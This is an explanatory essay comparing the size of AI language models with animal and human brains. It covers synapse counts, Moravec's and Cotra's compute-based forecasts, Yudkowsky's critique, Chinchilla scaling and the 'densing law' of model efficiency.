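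Ravens still do better than their neuron count would suggest. In one test of self-control, an animal must reach food in a transparent tube through the open end instead of pecking or grabbing at the side. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, which have several times as many cortical neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results across a wider set of tasks, but tested only eight hand-raised ravens. It also mentions the view that how brain areas are organised and connected matters more than size.

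The same count is a weak predictor among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied between individuals by 100% or more. Brain volume correlates with IQ scores at about 0.24, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

The most direct evidence about synapses comes from children. In 1979, Peter Huttenlocher found that synapse density in part of the frontal cortex peaked at the age of one or two, about 50% above the adult average, and then fell until the age of 16. Children therefore lose synapses during the years when they learn to read, calculate and plan. The extra synapses may make some kinds of learning easier, such as picking up a language, but adults, who have fewer, do better on most tests.

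Among animals with similarly built brains, more neurons in the cortex or pallium still generally go with more flexible behaviour. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which birds with more pallial neurons were also more innovative. But to find this relationship, researchers had to leave out most of the brain's neurons and compare only animals with similar brains. Nobody knows which of a language model's parameters to leave out to make a similar correction.

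### The 175-bee model

In 2023, members of an internet forum jokingly proposed a new unit for the size of AI models, the beepower, equal to a billion parameters. GPT-3, which has 175 billion, became "GPT-175bee". The calculation behind the unit is short:

1. A honeybee's mushroom bodies, the learning centres of its brain, have about 170,000 neurons. Reduce this to 140,000, because the counting method tends to give figures that are too high.
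2. Multiply by 7,000 synapses per neuron to get 980 million, or about a billion.
3. Treat one synapse as one parameter. GPT-3 then equals 175 bees.

The weakest input is the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron, which is an average for the human neocortex. Researchers have since mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly and found about 140,000 neurons with 50 million synapses, or roughly 360 per neuron. If bees are more like flies than people in this respect, their mushroom bodies have 50 million synapses, and GPT-3 has as many parameters as 3,500 bees have synapses in their mushroom bodies. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because some sources give 170,000 neurons for each of the two mushroom bodies, which would double the synapses and halve the number of bees.

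The third step is also a guess. It relies on findings that a synapse's strength carries about five bits and that models still work when their parameters are rounded to eight bits or even four. But the precision of a synapse or parameter is different from the amount of knowledge it stores.

The unit's inventors called it whimsical. They wanted to make large numbers easier to picture, as horsepower did for engines, and later matched models with other animals. By this measure, GPT-3 was close to a hedgehog or a quail. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, matched a chinchilla, although nobody had counted a chinchilla's synapses, so the figure came from rabbits.

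Comparing parameters with synapses works well enough for describing size. Kimi K3 has as many parameters as 2,800 bees have synapses, and a human neocortex has as many synapses as 140,000 bees. But the comparison fails to predict both what a model can do and what it can't. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which hedgehogs can't do, but it could not find food or avoid a predator, as a hedgehog does.

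### Moravec's forecast

More serious forecasts used the brain's computing speed instead of its synapse count. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started with the retina because it was the best-understood part of the nervous system. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations per second to do the retina's job, and multiplied this by about 10,000 to get 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in computing power and expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to arrive, by about 2010.

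Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations per second by the date he predicted, but human-level AI did not appear. He had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, which is much less than the computation needed to produce one. Kimi K3 needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second to write 50 tokens per second, so his figure turned out to be reasonable for running a capable system. But a computer of that speed would need about 3 million years to repeat the training run for GPT-6 Astra.

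### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this mistake in a draft report in 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, she used the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough. Her main route went from the brain to a training cost:

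1. Estimate how much computation the model would need to do for each second of experience. Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and took about 10¹⁶ FLOP as her central figure.
2. Assume that the model would have the same ratio of parameters to computation as the neural networks of the time. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Use scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a model of that size would need.
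4. Multiply by the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Predicting a word gives an answer almost at once, but running a company might take years.

The horizon length was the largest uncertainty. For a medium horizon, centred on about 30,000 seconds (eight hours), the median was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This corresponds to roughly 10¹⁴ examples, because 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴.

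Cotra combined three versions of this route with three other "anchors":

| Anchor | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
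| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The other 10% covered the possibility that all the estimates were much too low. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, does only 10²⁴ FLOP in total, but Cotra set the median of the lifetime estimate much higher. She did so because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a requirement that low would mean existing systems should already have been close to transformative.

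For evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over a billion years, her total works out to about 3,000 FLOP per second for each animal. Her total is close to the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's.

Cotra then used trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when developers could afford these amounts. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Biological Anchors* also gives these figures.

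### Yudkowsky's objection and the forecast's record

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay written as a dialogue with partly invented speakers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation differently too, and that the brain's total computation seems informative only because people know less about how either one uses computation than about how it uses energy.

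He argues that some tasks should take a chip far fewer operations than they take a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, so a brain can fit only about 100 consecutive steps into a quick act of perception and has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps in a row. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but parallelism doesn't help a slow machine speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.

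He also expected estimates based on the best method known today to tend to be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that, on this assumption, the techniques of 2006 with about 50 times as much computing power should have been enough to match anything AI could do in 2021, which he found implausible.

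Cotra's approach can be useful even if the eventual system uses computation quite differently from a brain. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force way to build AI, and Epoch AI's guide suggests treating its cost as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra thought her model gave too little probability to the later part of the century, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

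By 2026, Cotra's forecast looked too slow. She had assumed that effective computation, which counts both the amount of hardware used and the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective, reports that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, those rates give increases of about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could yet train one and measure the improvement. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of her forecast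 than on any other.

Tom Davidson's later version of the model, with corrected growth rates, gives a date of around 2030. The retrospective treats this as partial vindication because the date matches current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast, and the corrected growth rates rely on data that nobody had in 2020.

A better check is to convert recent training runs into Cotra's units. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be about 730 times as efficient after six years, and GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 70 times the median for the lifetime anchor, and no model has yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, so that anchor seems too low. The median for the short-horizon anchor is about 150 times larger than the converted figure, and that anchor may still prove roughly right.

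The anchors for longer horizons look less plausible than they did. In Cotra's calculation, the horizon was how long training has to wait for feedback. Models that learned mostly from predicting the next token, with almost immediate feedback, now complete some tasks that take people 27 hours, so models evidently can learn to do long tasks without training entirely on them. The retrospective rules out the shortest horizon because models passed that stage without transforming the world, but it treats the horizon as the length of task a model can plan for.

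The estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters has been less accurate, at least for the abilities that models have today, since Kimi K3 has about a hundredth as many. Yudkowsky's general point was that new methods could use computation differently. He said mixture-of-experts models would be an example if they succeeded, though he did not expect them to get far. Many of the largest models, including Kimi K3, now use the technique, so his general point has held up better than his expectation about this example.

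However, the retrospective also points out that no change of paradigm has made the trends in computation irrelevant, although Yudkowsky thought one probably would. Progress still comes largely from bigger training runs, as Cotra expected. She was right about what to measure, but the comparison with the brain contributed little to that success, because the trends would have been the same however many synapses the brain had.

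### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in interviews that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knew far more than any one person. He inferred that backpropagation, which computes the slopes for gradient descent, may be better than the brain's learning method at storing knowledge in connections.

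In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same numbers. They note that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that real neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones, so they think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence may need 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹.

In Hinton's view, one parameter is equivalent to at least 100 synapses, whereas Wright and colleagues' view is that one synapse is equivalent to at least 10 parameters. Comparing a trillion parameters with 100 trillion synapses cannot show which view is right, because each also depends on an assumption. Hinton assumes that the knowledge people can express is a fair measure of what their synapses hold, and Wright and colleagues assume that a machine would have to reproduce the complexity of neurons.

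Hinton's premise about knowledge is true. Kimi K3 could store about 5.6 × 10¹² bits of facts, more than 200 times the 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits a person could deliberately take in over 80 years. Per connection, the model could store about 8,000 times as much as the person.

But the person never had the chance to learn more. Hearing 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, would take roughly 10,000 years without a break at 200 words a minute. The comparison therefore shows that backpropagation can store a lot in each parameter when there is plenty of data, but not that the brain's method would do worse with the same data. People do better when data is scarce. A 13-year-old can hold a conversation that no model trained on as few words can match. Hinton has made a similar point himself, describing the brain as suited to few experiences and many connections. A test of facts also misses much of what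 synapses store, such as how to see and walk.

Wright and colleagues give their argument as one reason to build a new kind of hardware, in which the physical structure of a material such as glass would do a network's calculations. They say they do not know whether AI will need such large models. A model with 10¹⁸ parameters would be very hard to store and use. At eight bits each, the parameters would take up an exabyte, and reading them once at a trillion bits per second would take about 90 days.

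Training even 10¹⁵ parameters by present methods would take an enormous amount of computation and data. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the scaling example was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10¹⁵ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens and 1.2 × 10³² FLOP, about 130,000 times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra. The tokens would amount to nearly 70 times the usable stock of public human text, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens.

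Current models are strong evidence that expert work in mathematics and software does not require 10¹⁵ parameters. Kimi K3 has less than 0.3% of that number. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published. Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose the sizes of the models behind this year's proofs, but 10¹⁵ is more than 60 times the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5.

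Today's models fall short of humans in memory, judgement and physical tasks such as laundry, but these weaknesses are poor evidence that the models are too small. More parameters might help with some of them. But a model with fixed weights can't form lasting memories, whatever its size, and physical skill can require few connections, since a fruit fly walks, flies and lands on a fruit bowl with about 50 million synapses.

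### Why size misleads even among models

Parameter count is an unreliable guide even when both systems are language models. In 2022, DeepMind compared two models that had taken similar amounts of computation to train:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Loss predicted by the scaling formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

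Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and did better on nearly all the tests. Gopher had too many parameters and too little training data for the amount of computation used to train it.

Commercial models then shrank for a while. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to leaks, while Epoch AI estimates that its successor, GPT-4o, had about 200 billion. High demand gave developers a reason to build models that were cheap to run, and they had learned to train smaller models on more data, including text written by larger models. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers also improves results without adding parameters. Kimi K3 is only about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4 reportedly was, so size explains very little of the progress between 2023 and 2026.

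Small models often catch up with older large ones. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested models on questions from cybersecurity certifications. Larger models generally did better, but models with 14 and 24 billion parameters scored close to Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a model running on a single gaming graphics card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

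Centaur, the model of human choices, has 70 billion parameters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compared 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and found that training on psychology experiments mattered far more than size. Size helped mainly with kinds of experiment missing from the training data.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly smaller models catch up. They define a model's capability density as:

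density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, and its density is its effective size divided by its actual size. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models with up to about 0.8 billion parameters and measured how their loss on test answers fell with size. They used other models to work out how scores rise as loss falls. To find a model's effective size, they estimated the loss that matched its score, then the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach that loss.

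Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. One model with 2.4 billion parameters matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. In an updated study of 51 models, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, the doubling time was 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's article *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

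That would make a parameter about 11 times as useful each year, so the number of parameters needed to match a brain would keep falling. But much of the increase may come from training data. The reference models' effective size assumes training on a trillion tokens, while Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with about 80 billion parameters trained on a trillion. Its density would therefore be about 10 without any improvement in design. Extra training makes a model cheaper to run for its ability, but the training also costs money.

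The benchmarks are another weakness. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that test questions may have leaked into training data and that some developers optimise for popular tests, both of which would inflate the density of newer models. Several of them also work for ModelBest, the company behind the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in the study. They also found that most models made by compressing a larger one had a lower density than the original.

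The trend cannot continue for long. If density doubled every 3.5 months for ten years, it would increase by a factor of about 20 billion, so a model with around 130 parameters would match Kimi K3.

The doubling of density every 3.5 months does not seem to hold at all for stored facts. In the revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li tested whether newer models recall more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. If the trend held, scores should rise by about 0.013 a month. Across 100 open models, they rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li's explanation is that better training can make reasoning or instruction-following more compact, but obscure facts still take up parameters.
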